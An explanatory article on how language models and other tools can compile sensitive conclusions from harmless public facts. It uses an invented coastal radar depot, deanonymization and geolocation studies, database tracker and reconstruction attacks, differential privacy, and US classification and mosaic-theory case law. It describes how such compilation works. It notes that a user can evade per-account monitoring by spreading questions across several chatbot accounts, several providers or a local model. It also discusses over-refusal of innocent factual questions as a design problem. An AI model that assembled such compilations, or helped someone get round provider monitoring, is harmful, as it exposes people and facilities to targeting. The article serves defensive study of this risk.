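# Sensitive information compiled from public facts by language models

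## What the compilation problem is

Public facts that are harmless individually can become sensitive when combined. Intelligence agencies have long worried that an enemy could learn a secret by piecing together newspapers and official paperwork. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have renewed this worry because they read quickly and can search the web on their own. Military sites and infrastructure are an obvious concern because so many ordinary public records mention them.

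An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose a country watches its coast with a chain of radars, all of a model called the Dunlin, and a defense contractor runs a small depot for them near the town of Marrowick. Neither the radar nor the town exists. Anyone can look up these five items:

| Item | Publisher | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Job advert | The contractor | A vacancy in Marrowick for a technician to keep the coast's one reserve Dunlin ready, in case another radar fails |
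| Planning notice | The town council | A new workshop roof for a yard on Quarry Road, with work from June to August |
| Tender | The contractor | A request for bids to store one radar trailer inland while its workshop is closed, with no dates or address |
| Photograph | A local newspaper | Runners in a charity race on Quarry Road, with a Dunlin antenna on a trailer in the yard behind them |
| Bus timetable | The bus company | A workers' service to the Quarry Road yard, Monday to Friday only |

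A reader who has all five items can conclude that the coast's only reserve radar will be in storage inland from June to August, and that nobody will be at work to fetch it at weekends. If a radar fails on a Friday night in July, its stretch of coast will probably go unwatched until Monday. The conclusion depends on every item. Without the advert, the trailer in the photograph could be one of many. Only the photograph connects the contractor to the yard on Quarry Road, and only the planning notice gives dates. Without the tender, a reader would assume that the radar stays put, and without the timetable, they would have no reason to think about weekends.

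A compilation is a set of items that someone has put together, which may reveal something no single item reveals. Aggregation risk is the harm a compilation makes possible beyond what its items make possible separately. If the contractor had written in the advert that the reserve radar would be away all summer, the aggregation risk would be small, because the other four items would add little to the harm the advert made possible alone.

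Official definitions are similar. In *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) warns federal agencies that publish data of a "mosaic effect": a data set that poses no risk in isolation may compromise privacy, national security or law enforcement once someone combines it with other available information. Agencies must therefore consider what else is public before they release anything sensitive. OMB also tells them to favor openness when they are in doubt about releasing public data. Marrowick faces the same trade-off between openness and risk, because job seekers, neighbors, bidders and bus passengers need the items in the table.

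*Information Environment* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, notes that a single piece of data about military personnel or equipment can seem insignificant because nobody regards it as sensitive, while many pieces together can reveal sensitive or even classified information. Similarly, NLnet Labs' *Does Open Data Reveal National Critical Infrastructures?* found that several Dutch open data sets together can reveal areas where critical sectors overlap, even though one data set alone may pose no security risk.

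### Gathering, linking and inference

People use "putting facts together" for three different activities, and much confusion follows.

Gathering saves the next reader work but adds no new facts. Someone who copies the five Marrowick items into one folder has gathered them. Everything in the folder was already public, and a reader still has to work out what it means.

Linking shows that two records concern the same thing. The job advert mentions a contractor and a radar, and the planning notice gives a street, but neither has both the radar and the street. The photograph shows a Dunlin antenna behind the fence on Quarry Road, which establishes that the contractor's depot and the council's yard are the same place.

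Inference means deducing a fact that nobody has stated. A reader can deduce from the lack of a weekend bus that nobody works at the depot at weekends, even though no document about the depot includes that fact.

Gathering facts can leave some out, but linking and inference can create false ones. For example, there may be a second yard on Quarry Road, or the weekend shift may drive to work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model makes mistakes when linking records about people. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, stripped the direct identifiers from summaries of their posts, and asked a model with web search to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people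 who publish their own names are easier to find than people who hide them, so the share of correct names would probably be lower for people who hide theirs.

British government security staff use a similar division. *Considerations for Security Advisors* (2023) separates aggregation by accumulation, where the volume of data matters, from aggregation by association, where the connections matter. It also defines "latent intelligence" as consequential and sometimes unintended information that a person can work out from large amounts of data, which is close to inference. In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), which concerns AI systems that build profiles of individuals, the most serious category of exposure is a pattern that "does not exist in any single source". Inference is hard for anyone protecting a site to deal with because they can't remove or restrict a fact that nobody has written down.

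### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection a public fact has because it takes effort to find and connect to other facts. The phrase became common through a 1989 US Supreme Court case. Journalists had asked the FBI for one man's rap sheet, a summary of a person's arrests, charges and convictions. The Court allowed the FBI to withhold it, even though much of what goes into a rap sheet is already on the public record somewhere. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the justices saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and a computerized summary in one place. The Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) advised other agencies that a person can keep a substantial privacy interest in information that was once available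 to the public somewhere. The reasoning about effort also applies to information that isn't about a person, such as facts about a radar depot.

Information can therefore be public without being easy to obtain. Anyone may look at it, but obtaining it can take time, money and know-how. A person interested in radars has no reason to read the Marrowick planning notice, since the word "radar" does not appear in it. The newspaper's caption is about a charity race, so a search for the Dunlin will not bring up the photograph, and a reader who does come across it must recognize the antenna. Hardly anyone would think to check the bus timetable. The objection that "it was all public anyway" is true of each item but ignores most of the work, which is finding the items and recognizing what they show.

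This protection was weakening before language models arrived. Search engines made documents much easier to find, and data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, removed much of the work of gathering it. GAO cites Duke University researchers who bought data on US service members for as little as 12.5 cents a person.

Models may make the remaining steps faster and less expensive. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argues in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) that much of what protects people, programs and facilities from intelligence work is "not secrecy so much as cost". In one of its tests, models read simulated social media posts and worked out which accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case ran to about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take an analyst two and a half hours just to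 read. One of its models delivered a complete assessment in about 11 minutes, though the comparison doesn't show whether the model or an analyst would have done the job better. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each profile their system tried to identify, and they conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. The same may not hold for depots and power stations, because information about a site is scattered across the files of unrelated organizations, while a person leaves years of posts written in the same style.

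### Classification and open-source intelligence

Classification is a government's formal system for keeping information secret. Officials mark information according to the damage its release would do. In the United States the levels are Confidential, for damage to national security; Secret, for serious damage; and Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage. A reader needs a security clearance for the relevant level and a need to know the particular information. Britain's lowest tier, OFFICIAL, covers most government business, with SECRET and TOP SECRET above it. Compilations don't fit this system well, because officials mark recorded information and the sensitive fact may not be recorded anywhere. Both countries do let officials mark a combination higher than its parts. But the system covers only information that the government and those working for it produce or handle, so it might apply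 to the contractor at Marrowick but not to the newspaper or the bus company.

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is the work of finding, checking and combining publicly available material to answer a question. Spies, journalists, human rights investigators and hobbyists all do it. An OSINT researcher starts from a question, such as where the reserve radar will be in July, and looks for relevant material. Much of the skill is in checking that material. At Marrowick, the researcher would want to know whether the photograph is older than the advert, whether the council actually approved the roof, and whether there is a staff car park. GAO's investigators did this kind of work when they searched for public material about US forces and built hypothetical scenarios from what they found. Pentagon officials told them that the scenarios were realistic, which indicates what an adversary could do but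 not how often adversaries do it.

### Three ways a model can supply a fact

A language model is a program trained on an enormous collection of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and they contain whatever the model retains of its training text.

The model can answer from its weights alone. Memorization means storing text or facts in the weights, and latent reasoning means combining stored facts without writing out the steps. If books and websites describe the Dunlin at length, a model may well be able to describe the antenna, but it will have no information about a planning notice that the council posted after training ended. Anthropic tested this kind of knowledge by asking models where photographs were taken, without search or other tools. Across 6,000 photographs, the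 best model's median error was 37 kilometers.

A user can also give the model documents. If someone uploads all five Marrowick items and asks what follows from them, the user has gathered the information, and the model links it and draws the inference. Anthropic's test with the simulated accounts worked this way.

The model can also act as a search agent, which runs its own searches, reads the results and decides what to look for next. Its user might type only the name of the town. In a third Anthropic test, models with a search tool estimated where Twitter users lived from a week of their posts, and the best model's median error was about 20 kilometers. The posts had been public since 2010, so the models might have memorized them. To tell recall from inference, Anthropic gave the models the pseudonyms of 185 users without their posts. No model did better than always guessing "New York City".

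The three routes often mix, as when a model uses stored knowledge of the antenna to interpret an uploaded photograph. They still need separate treatment because different remedies work on each. If the council takes the planning notice off its website, a search agent may no longer find it, but a copy on a user's laptop or a trace in a model's weights will remain.

### Refusals and uplift

Developers set refusal policies, which are rules for which requests a model should decline, and train their models to follow them. Some add a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks certain uses. Anthropic says it has introduced new classifiers against surveillance and weapons work. In a procedural request, the user asks for steps, such as how to make something. In a factual request, the user asks what, where, who or when. Compilation consists largely of factual requests that look innocent.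 Refusing to tell a passenger when the bus to Quarry Road runs would be over-refusal, which means declining a request that the model should have answered, yet the timetable is one of the five pieces. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes the same difficulty in systems of several AI agents, where each agent's answer is harmless and the sensitive attribute emerges only when someone combines the answers.

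Uplift is the usual term for how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available, such as a search engine and patience. A patient person could solve Marrowick without a model, perhaps over a weekend, so an experiment in which a model solves it would show that the model is capable but would not measure uplift. To measure uplift, researchers would have to give the same question to people with a search engine and to people who also have the model, then compare how many reach the right answer, how long they take, and how many are confident in a wrong answer.

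Few of the experiments above come close to that design. Anthropic had no human results on its own photographs and instead used scores from players of GeoGuessr, an online game of guessing locations. Lermen and colleagues note that their agent relied on commercial web search whose workings they could not see, so they could not separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. They think models succeed mainly by cutting cost, since a skilled investigator would also recognize the clues their system used.

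Reducing the time and money a search takes can still provide substantial uplift. A patient person spends a weekend researching one depot, while a program that costs a few dollars a run can attempt the same research for every depot on the coast. How much this matters depends on who is searching. A foreign intelligence service already employs patient people, so the program mostly lets it investigate more sites. Someone working alone might not attempt the search at all without it.

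## How harmless facts combine in theory

The smallest possible compilation has two items. Let S be a secret digit that is 1 if the reserve radar is at Marrowick and 0 if it is away. Someone who knows S tosses a fair coin and publishes the result as A, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Elsewhere they publish a second digit, B, which is the same as S if the coin came up tails and the opposite of S if it came up heads. Anyone who has both digits can recover S by taking their exclusive or, written xor, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match.

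| A | B | S = A xor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reader who has only one of the digits learns nothing about where the radar is. A is a coin toss, and B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 wherever the radar is, because it depends on the same toss. A reader who has both digits knows the radar's location.

An official who reviewed A and B one at a time would be right to approve both. Checking each item separately can therefore miss the sensitive information entirely, and no improvement to item-by-item review would catch this case. Real documents rarely divide this neatly. The Marrowick job advert, for example, reveals something by itself.

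### Narrowing a list

Most compilations work by elimination. Suppose a reader knows that the contractor's depot is near Marrowick but doesn't have the photograph that places it on Quarry Road. The district has 512 industrial buildings, and the reader has three clues: the depot has a yard big enough to turn a radar trailer, a workers' bus stops outside, and builders are replacing a roof there this summer. One building in eight fits each clue. If the clues are independent, so that a building with a large yard is no more likely than any other to have a bus stop or a new roof, the number of possible buildings falls from 512 to 64, then 8, then 1.

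The same result can be stated in bits, where one bit is the information that cuts a list of equally likely candidates in half. Finding the depot among 512 candidates takes nine bits, because halving 512 nine times leaves 1. Each clue cuts the list to an eighth, which is three halvings, or three bits, so the three clues together supply all nine. Any one clue alone would leave 64 candidates.

Clues often overlap, though. Large yards and workers' buses are both more common at large employers, so half of the buildings with a large yard might also have a bus stop, instead of one in eight. The bus clue then provides one bit of information instead of three, and the reader is left with four candidates. If every building with a large yard has a bus stop, the bus clue adds nothing.

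| | Start | Large yard | Workers' bus | New roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent clues | 512 | 64 | 8 | 1 |
| Yard and bus partly overlap | 512 | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Yard and bus fully overlap | 512 | 64 | 64 | 8 |

The xor digits have the opposite effect, since each provides zero bits of information alone but together they provide one. Adding up what each item reveals separately can therefore overstate or understate what a compilation reveals.

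One in eight is only an average, so even independent clues won't divide a real list as neatly as in the top row. The depot fits all three clues, and each of the other 511 buildings has a 1 in 512 chance of fitting them too. On average, the reader will be left with the depot and about one other building.

### Errors multiply too

So far every clue has been true. Suppose instead that a conclusion depends on six facts, each with a 90% chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With ten such facts, it would be about 35%. More facts can support a more specific conclusion, but they also make it more likely that at least one is wrong.

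The 90% figure is realistic for some systems. When Lermen and colleagues' model named the person behind a forum account, it was right about nine times in ten. A mistake may also go unnoticed. A reader of the Marrowick clues who misjudges the size of the depot's yard will rule out the right depot at the first step, and may still be left with a wrong one at the end.

Overlapping sources can reduce the risk of error. Suppose each of the six facts is a yes-or-no matter, and the reader finds two independent sources for each, both 90% reliable, which agree. Each fact is then about 99% likely to be right, and all six together about 93%. But the reader has to find twelve items instead of six, and the second source adds nothing if it copied the first.

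### Databases with several levels of secrecy

Database researchers worked on these problems decades before language models existed. They were trying to build multilevel databases, which hold records at several levels of classification and show each user only the records their clearance covers. *NCSC Technical Report*, a review by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, describes two problems with such databases. The inference problem is that users can deduce highly classified information from less classified records they are allowed to see. The aggregation problem arises when a collection needs a higher classification than any item in it. The traditional example, which the review credits to Lunt's 1989 paper "Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies", is an intelligence agency's phone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is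 classified.

Some aggregation problems have a simple solution. The existence of a company and of an agency may be public, while the fact that one works for the other is secret. Denning and Lunt proposed storing the companies and the agencies in separate tables, and the pairings in a third table with a higher classification. The phone book is harder because there is no pairing to classify, and nobody can say how many entries are too many. Ashby and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what the agency wants to protect. It could be the total number of staff, the size of one office or the names of people with special skills, and each would need a different limit. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, argue that owners should be able to specify the secrets they want to protect, and then control how much they disclose about each.

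Once an owner has named a secret, withholding one item may be enough to protect it. Lin, another researcher whose work the review covers, defined a "simple aggregate" as a set that is sensitive as a whole although no smaller part of it is. The two xor digits are an example. Removing any item from such a set makes the rest safe. One item may also belong to several sets. Suppose the sensitive sets are A, B and C; A, C and F; D, F, Y and Z; and E, F, G and H. Withholding only A and F leaves all four incomplete.

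Hinke looked for compilations by drawing the database as a network, with things as points and known relationships as lines between them. If a secret line joins two points, the designer checks whether a path of less secret lines also joins them. At Marrowick, the contractor might keep its depot's address secret, but the advert connects the contractor to the Dunlin and the photograph connects the Dunlin to Quarry Road. This method finds simple chains but misses more complex inferences. Raising the classification of one link may break a chain, but this doesn't help if the link is already public.

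Many of these researchers considered only inferences in which both the evidence and the conclusion were in the database, a restriction they called a closed-world assumption. Real adversaries also use specialist knowledge, common sense and other documents. Ashby and colleagues conclude that no general solution to the inference problem is possible, because no database can account for everything its users know or how they reason.

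### Statistics that reveal individuals

A statistical database is supposed to be safer because it gives out only counts, totals and averages for groups. An obvious attack is to ask about a group of one, so operators blocked queries that matched too few records. They also blocked queries that matched nearly all records, since subtracting the answer from the overall total would reveal the figure for the few left out.

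*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that this rule hardly protects anyone. Its example is an invented college with 12 employees, whose database answers a query only if it matches between two and ten people. A questioner wants to know Dodd's salary and knows that she is the only female computer science professor. The five women at the college earn $90,000 in total, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000 in total. The database permits both queries, and the difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary. As with the xor digits, neither answer alone reveals it.

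A tracker is a group that makes such subtractions possible. Denning and colleagues also found "general trackers", which work for every record in a database. In the college's database, "all men" is one. With a general tracker, a questioner can work out the answer to any blocked query from at most six permitted queries. Almost all databases have a general tracker, and a questioner can usually find one by guessing. The paper concludes that compromise is "straightforward and cheap", but its proof assumes that answers are exact, that questioners can define groups however they like, and that the records don't change during the attack. To learn about a particular person, the questioner must also know enough to single them out.

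Giving approximate answers is a natural response. Dinur and Nissim tested how well this protects people in 2003, and *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains their results. In Dinur and Nissim's setup, each person in the database has a yes-or-no secret, such as whether they have a certain illness. The attacker knows enough other information to tell the people apart, and can ask how many members of a group have "yes" as their secret.

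Suppose there are 100 people, each with a "yes" or "no" to hide, and an attacker asks how many people in each possible group are a "yes". Each answer may be off by up to 5. The attacker then writes down any list of yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within 5. At least one such list exists, because the true list fits. If the attacker's list marked 11 people "no" who should be "yes", then for the group of those 11 the true count would be 11 and the list's count would be 0, and no answer can be within 5 of both. The list can therefore contain at most ten mistakes of that kind and, by the same argument, at most ten in the other direction, so at least 80 of its 100 entries are correct.

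That attack is impractical, because 100 people form more than a million trillion trillion groups. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that an attacker can recover nearly every secret with a number of random queries roughly proportional to the number of people, provided that the errors are well below the square root of the number of people. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so answers that are off by only a few people are far too accurate to protect the secrets. Researchers have used such an attack in practice to reconstruct data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent it, and a 2018 demonstration by the US Census Bureau of this kind of attack led it to change how it protected the 2020 census.

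These theorems concern counts and totals from a single set of records, so they don't measure how much a planning notice or a bus timetable reveals. But they do show that the xor problem matters in practice, because the answers together exposed individuals even though operators had set sensible limits on each one.

### Adding up the losses

Differential privacy, which grew out of the reconstruction results, uses a number, ε (epsilon), to limit how much each release can reveal about any one person. It requires some randomness in every answer. Changing one person's record can multiply or divide the probability of any given answer by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. If ε is 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 11%, so the answer is only weak evidence about that person.

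These losses add up. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) proves that the total ε of a set of independent releases is no greater than the sum of their separate values. As with the bits in the depot example, the probabilities of independent events multiply, so their exponents add. Ten releases at 0.1 give a total of 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7. A hundred give a total of 10 and a factor of about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. The sum can overstate the loss, because it assumes the worst case, in which the random noise in every release falls the same way. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2015) describes a tighter bound for operators who accept a small probability that the guarantee fails. The loss then grows roughly with the square root of the number of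 releases, so quadrupling the releases about doubles the loss.

An operator can therefore set a privacy budget and stop answering when it runs out. If the budget covers everything released from the data, whoever receives it, users gain nothing by pooling their answers.

Ordinary anonymization can fail when organizations independently release data about some of the same people, as Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) showed in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*. If one hospital's data narrows a patient's illness to asthma, diabetes or flu, and another's narrows it to diabetes or anemia, a reader who has both knows that it is diabetes. In their experiments, even a simple attack of this type could breach privacy. Differential privacy provably resists such attacks, whatever else the attacker knows, so organizations that use it can combine their protection without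 coordinating.

This result is the closest of these to the situation on the open web, where publishers don't coordinate, but it depends on noise that most public documents can't contain. For example, builders need the right street and bus passengers need the right time. Another limitation is that differential privacy hides what depends on one person's record, while the facts about the Marrowick depot are spread across the records of several organizations.

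### Why a running total fails on the open web

Ordinary access controls determine whether a user may see a particular record. They do not track what the user has already seen, as Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) noted in *Secure Databases*. Some later designs did. LOCK Data Views, a project that Ashby and colleagues describe, logged the files used to answer questions from users with low clearance. Once those users had seen enough to reveal something sensitive, the system could raise the classification of the next answer.

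In the depot example, such a system might cut each user off after six of the nine bits, which would leave eight candidate buildings. This can work if one operator holds all the relevant facts, every question goes through its system, each user has a single known identity, and the operator knows which secret it is protecting. A closed database with cleared staff and individual logins comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Even there, users can collude or gather facts too slowly for anyone to notice. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo add that aggregation can also happen outside the database, when people talk to each other.

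The open web has no single operator. The council, the newspaper and the bus company each publish their own item and have no record of what a reader has seen elsewhere. Accounts don't reliably identify people either. Someone with three chatbot accounts can ask for one clue from each, so that no account receives more than three bits but the person gets all nine. Using models from three different companies has the same effect, because each company sees only a third of the questions, and if a model runs on the user's own computer, no company need see them at all. A provider can monitor one user's questions across a conversation, but it can't account for what the same person asked elsewhere.

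The provider also doesn't know that a radar at Marrowick matters, so it has no reason to treat a question about a bus there as one of several facts that together reveal something sensitive. Governments could give providers a list of sensitive sites and the facts that would expose them, but that list would itself be a dangerous compilation.

A privacy budget counts all users together, which would deal with the multiple accounts. But the five Marrowick items are already public, so the budget would be exceeded before anyone queried a model. Limits on release could only restrict the help a model gives in finding and interpreting what publishers have already released.

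Most of this theory leaves that help out. Denning and Morgenstern, whose work Ashby and colleagues summarize, scored an inference from 0 to 1 by the share of uncertainty about a secret that a piece of information removes. Each independent clue about the depot scores one third, and all three together score 1. They recognized two serious drawbacks. The uncertainty is difficult or impossible to calculate in practice, and the score doesn't reflect how much work the inference takes. An encrypted message, for example, can score 1 because someone could in principle try every key, even if nobody could ever finish. The Marrowick items score the same whether they are in one folder or scattered across five websites. Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security Control Method For Databases*, expected the problem to grow as people used expert systems, an early form of AI, alongside databases.

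## Classification rules and court rulings on withholding compiled records

The current rule, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), lets American officials classify a compilation even when every item in it is unclassified. Courts have gone further and let agencies withhold a single harmless record because an enemy might combine it with other information.

### The test for a compilation

Under section 1.7(e) of the order, an official may classify a compilation if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

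A folder of a thousand planning notices therefore doesn't qualify on volume alone; the official must be able to point to a connection that emerges from them. It is less clear whether a total qualifies. The intelligence agency's phone book, for example, might reveal a headcount, which is arguably neither an association nor a relationship.

The ordinary standards have four conditions. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must belong to the US government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons systems, military operations or the vulnerabilities of installations. The official must have reason to expect that disclosure could damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified must leave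 it unclassified.

Suppose the Dunlin radars belonged to the United States and a military analyst wrote a memo based on the five Marrowick items. The memo would show that the coast's only reserve radar is out of reach at weekends. None of the items states this, and the damage is easy to describe, so an official could classify the memo. If the job advert had already stated this, the memo would fail the test.

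Classifying the memo would not remove the five items from the five public websites or bind anyone outside the government who reached the same conclusion. When a private company's model answers a question from a member of the public, the government doesn't own, produce or control the answer, so the order doesn't make it classified, even if it matches the memo word for word. Criminal laws on defense information might still apply to what the user does with the answer. If an agency hires the company to run the model, however, the company produces the answer for the government, and an official could classify it.

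Order 13526 remains in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises classification across the government, and its director describes the order as the source of the current rules in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). ISOO's list of notices, with entries up to November 2026, still includes a 2017 clarification of classification by compilation. People who think officials have wrongly classified something can eventually appeal to a panel of senior officials and experts. More than 1,200 appeals are waiting, over half of them because an agency missed a deadline.

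It is hard to tell how often officials use the compilation rule. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, the last government-wide figures are from 2017, when officials made 58,501 new classification decisions and carried earlier decisions over into other documents about 49 million times.

Nuclear weapons information is the main exception to the order. It falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on their use to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition covers data the government doesn't own and didn't produce, and no official has to classify the data first. Under the interpretation the government used against *The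 Progressive* magazine in 1979, someone who works out a weapon design from public sources has created Restricted Data. A private model's answer could therefore be Restricted Data too. The act would not apply at Marrowick, because a radar's location is not nuclear data.

### Rules written for records

The government has begun to apply its secrecy rules to AI, but mainly to what officials put into a model. In March, ISOO (2026) issued guidance that forbids agency staff to enter classified or controlled unclassified information into AI systems that are online or lack the right accreditation. The guidance has no rule for compilations that a model produces. Since the Marrowick items are all public, an official could apparently paste them into a commercial chatbot and receive a conclusion that the official's own agency might have classified.

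Feldman, in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), argues that older intelligence rules fit AI models badly because they assume separate records that people can label, search and delete. Feldman is discussing a different order, Executive Order 12333, which governs what intelligence agencies may collect, keep and share, particularly about Americans. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that these rules apply when they train a model further on such data.

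Rules on deleting information are hard to apply to language models. Under Defense Department rules, an agency may keep unevaluated information about Americans for no more than five years. An agency can remove a page from a filing cabinet, but if it has trained a model on that page, the page's influence is spread across billions of weights, and the agency might have to discard the whole model. Rules on sharing are also hard to apply, because an agency can't hand over part of a model as it could part of a file. Feldman expects cautious agencies to buy commercial models that they can't inspect instead of adapting their own.

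Executive Order 13526 has a similar limitation. Even if a model could work out the Marrowick conclusion, officials would have no text to mark as classified until someone asked a question that led the model to state it.

Feldman would base the rules on what a model's user sees, which would suit compilations better because the sensitive fact may first appear in the answer. But Feldman's recommended filters look for personal details such as names and identity numbers, which software can often recognize by their form. A sentence saying that a yard is empty at weekends has no such recognizable form. Feldman also notes that existing rules are easier to apply to a model that looks things up in a separate database, because the documents stay separate. That would achieve little at Marrowick, where every document would pass a check on its own.

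### The mosaic theory in court

The mosaic theory is the legal argument that the government may withhold a harmless item because an adversary could combine it with other information to learn something sensitive. The government need not possess that other information. Section 1.7(e), by contrast, protects a compilation but not the individual items in it.

The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, gave an early version of the theory in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency (NSA), among others, for intercepting their international messages without warrants. The NSA had put about 1,200 Americans on its watchlists and had sent other agencies about 2,000 reports. It refused to confirm or deny that it had intercepted any particular plaintiff's messages.

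The government relied on the state secrets privilege, which allows it to keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The Secretary of Defense said in an affidavit that an answer would reveal how the NSA collected and analyzed communications, and gave the trial judge a classified explanation to read in private. The judge accepted the claim for one interception program but rejected it for another, about which much was already public. The appeals court accepted it for both. It compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from many harmless-looking pieces, and required the government to show only a reasonable danger that an answer would expose secrets. Without an answer, the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted anything.

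Most of the later cases arose under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency must release them unless it can show that one of nine exemptions applies. The exemption for classified records covers only those that are "in fact properly classified" under an executive order (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Exemption 1*). An agency that relies on it to withhold a compilation must therefore be ready to defend the classification under section 1.7(e). Agencies have also used the mosaic theory with exemptions that don't depend on classification.

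In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions that had worked on a CIA program to modify human behavior. The CIA had already named many of the institutions but withheld others. It relied on a statute that made its director responsible for protecting intelligence sources, and argued that someone who knew the field could often deduce a researcher's identity from the institution. The Supreme Court agreed. The CIA had to show that the researchers were intelligence sources, but not that they would have refused to help without a promise of secrecy. The Court also held that the director's decisions deserved "great deference" because he knew the whole picture and judges did not. The D.C. Circuit relied on that passage in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003).

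The 2003 case concerned people whom the government detained after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government held more than 700 on immigration charges, 134 on criminal charges, and an undisclosed number as witnesses. Civil liberties and other groups, citing press reports of mistreatment, asked for the detainees' names, their lawyers' names, and the dates and places of arrest and detention. Two senior counterterrorism officials replied in written declarations that a full list would show terrorists how the investigation was progressing and which of their members the government had detained. They said terrorists could then change their plans or intimidate witnesses.

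The trial judge ordered the government to release the names. She found no evidence in the declarations that the detainees were connected to terrorism, and thought that terrorist groups probably already knew which of their members were in custody. She also ruled that the mosaic theory applied only to classified information, whereas the government was relying on an exemption for law enforcement records. But she let the government withhold the dates and places, accepting that they would help someone looking for patterns in the investigation.

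The appeals court reversed the order on the names by two votes to one. The plaintiffs pointed out that names like these appear in arrest warrants and jail records, which are traditionally public. The judges answered that a complete list would be "a comprehensive diagram" of the investigation. They said they could not assess how likely it was that terrorists already knew who was in custody, but that a full list could still confirm what they suspected. The government needed only credible concerns from officials with relevant expertise and a rational link between disclosure and the harm. It did not have to show that each detainee had ties to terrorism.

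In dissent, Judge Tatel accused the majority of turning deference into acquiescence. In a related case, the Sixth Circuit accepted that judges should defer to the government on terrorism but held that the government could not close a whole category of deportation hearings. The Supreme Court declined to hear the detainee case in January 2004 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Detainee names stay secret to protect 'national security'*, 2004).

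The detainee ruling also made section 1.7(e) a less important limit. Nobody had classified the names, so no official had to identify an additional relationship and describe the damage disclosure would cause. The government obtained much the same protection for its compilation by predicting that disclosure would interfere with an investigation.

### Effort, privacy and explosives maps

None of these rulings depended on how hard the pieces were to find, but effort was central to *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the rap sheet case in which the Supreme Court recognized practical obscurity. The FBI didn't have to show that anyone would misuse the rap sheet. The Court ruled that the government could refuse all such third-party requests for private citizens' records without weighing each one.

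The Freedom of Information Act exists mainly to let people examine what the government does, which also mattered in the rap sheet case. A private citizen's criminal record reveals little about that, while a list of detainees reveals much more. The plaintiffs in the 2003 case wanted such a list partly to investigate mistreatment. The D.C. Circuit did not weigh this public interest because the exemption it applied doesn't require it to. A court that applied the rap sheet reasoning to security cases would therefore need to consider what the public loses through secrecy, as well as how secrecy keeps the information hard to compile.

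*Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) is the closest of these cases to the problem of military sites. Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington State, asked for data and maps showing how far the effects of an explosion in its munitions stores could reach. The Navy uses such data to decide how far apart to keep explosives and other facilities. It refused his request, arguing that disclosure would endanger the base and the people nearby. It relied on an exemption for records about an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices", which lower courts had stretched over three decades to cover many kinds of sensitive information.

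The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against the Navy. It acknowledged the security concern but held that the word "personnel" limits the exemption to matters such as hiring, pay and working conditions. The Court noted that the Navy could have classified the data or asked Congress for a new law, and it did not decide whether the exemption for law enforcement records applied. Congress soon gave the Defense Department the power to withhold unclassified information that would reveal vulnerabilities in its critical infrastructure, including explosives safety information. To use this power, an official must decide in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for secrecy.

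Under *Milner*, judges may defer to officials about what an enemy could do with a map, but officials can withhold the map only if the wording of an exemption covers it. The Court didn't decide whether an attacker could use the maps in that case, or whether they would add much to what was already public.

### Criticism and the government's reply

Legal scholar David Pozen accepts that adversaries can combine harmless items of information. But in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), he argues that agencies have applied the mosaic theory in ways that nobody can disprove, and that judges should examine it more closely.

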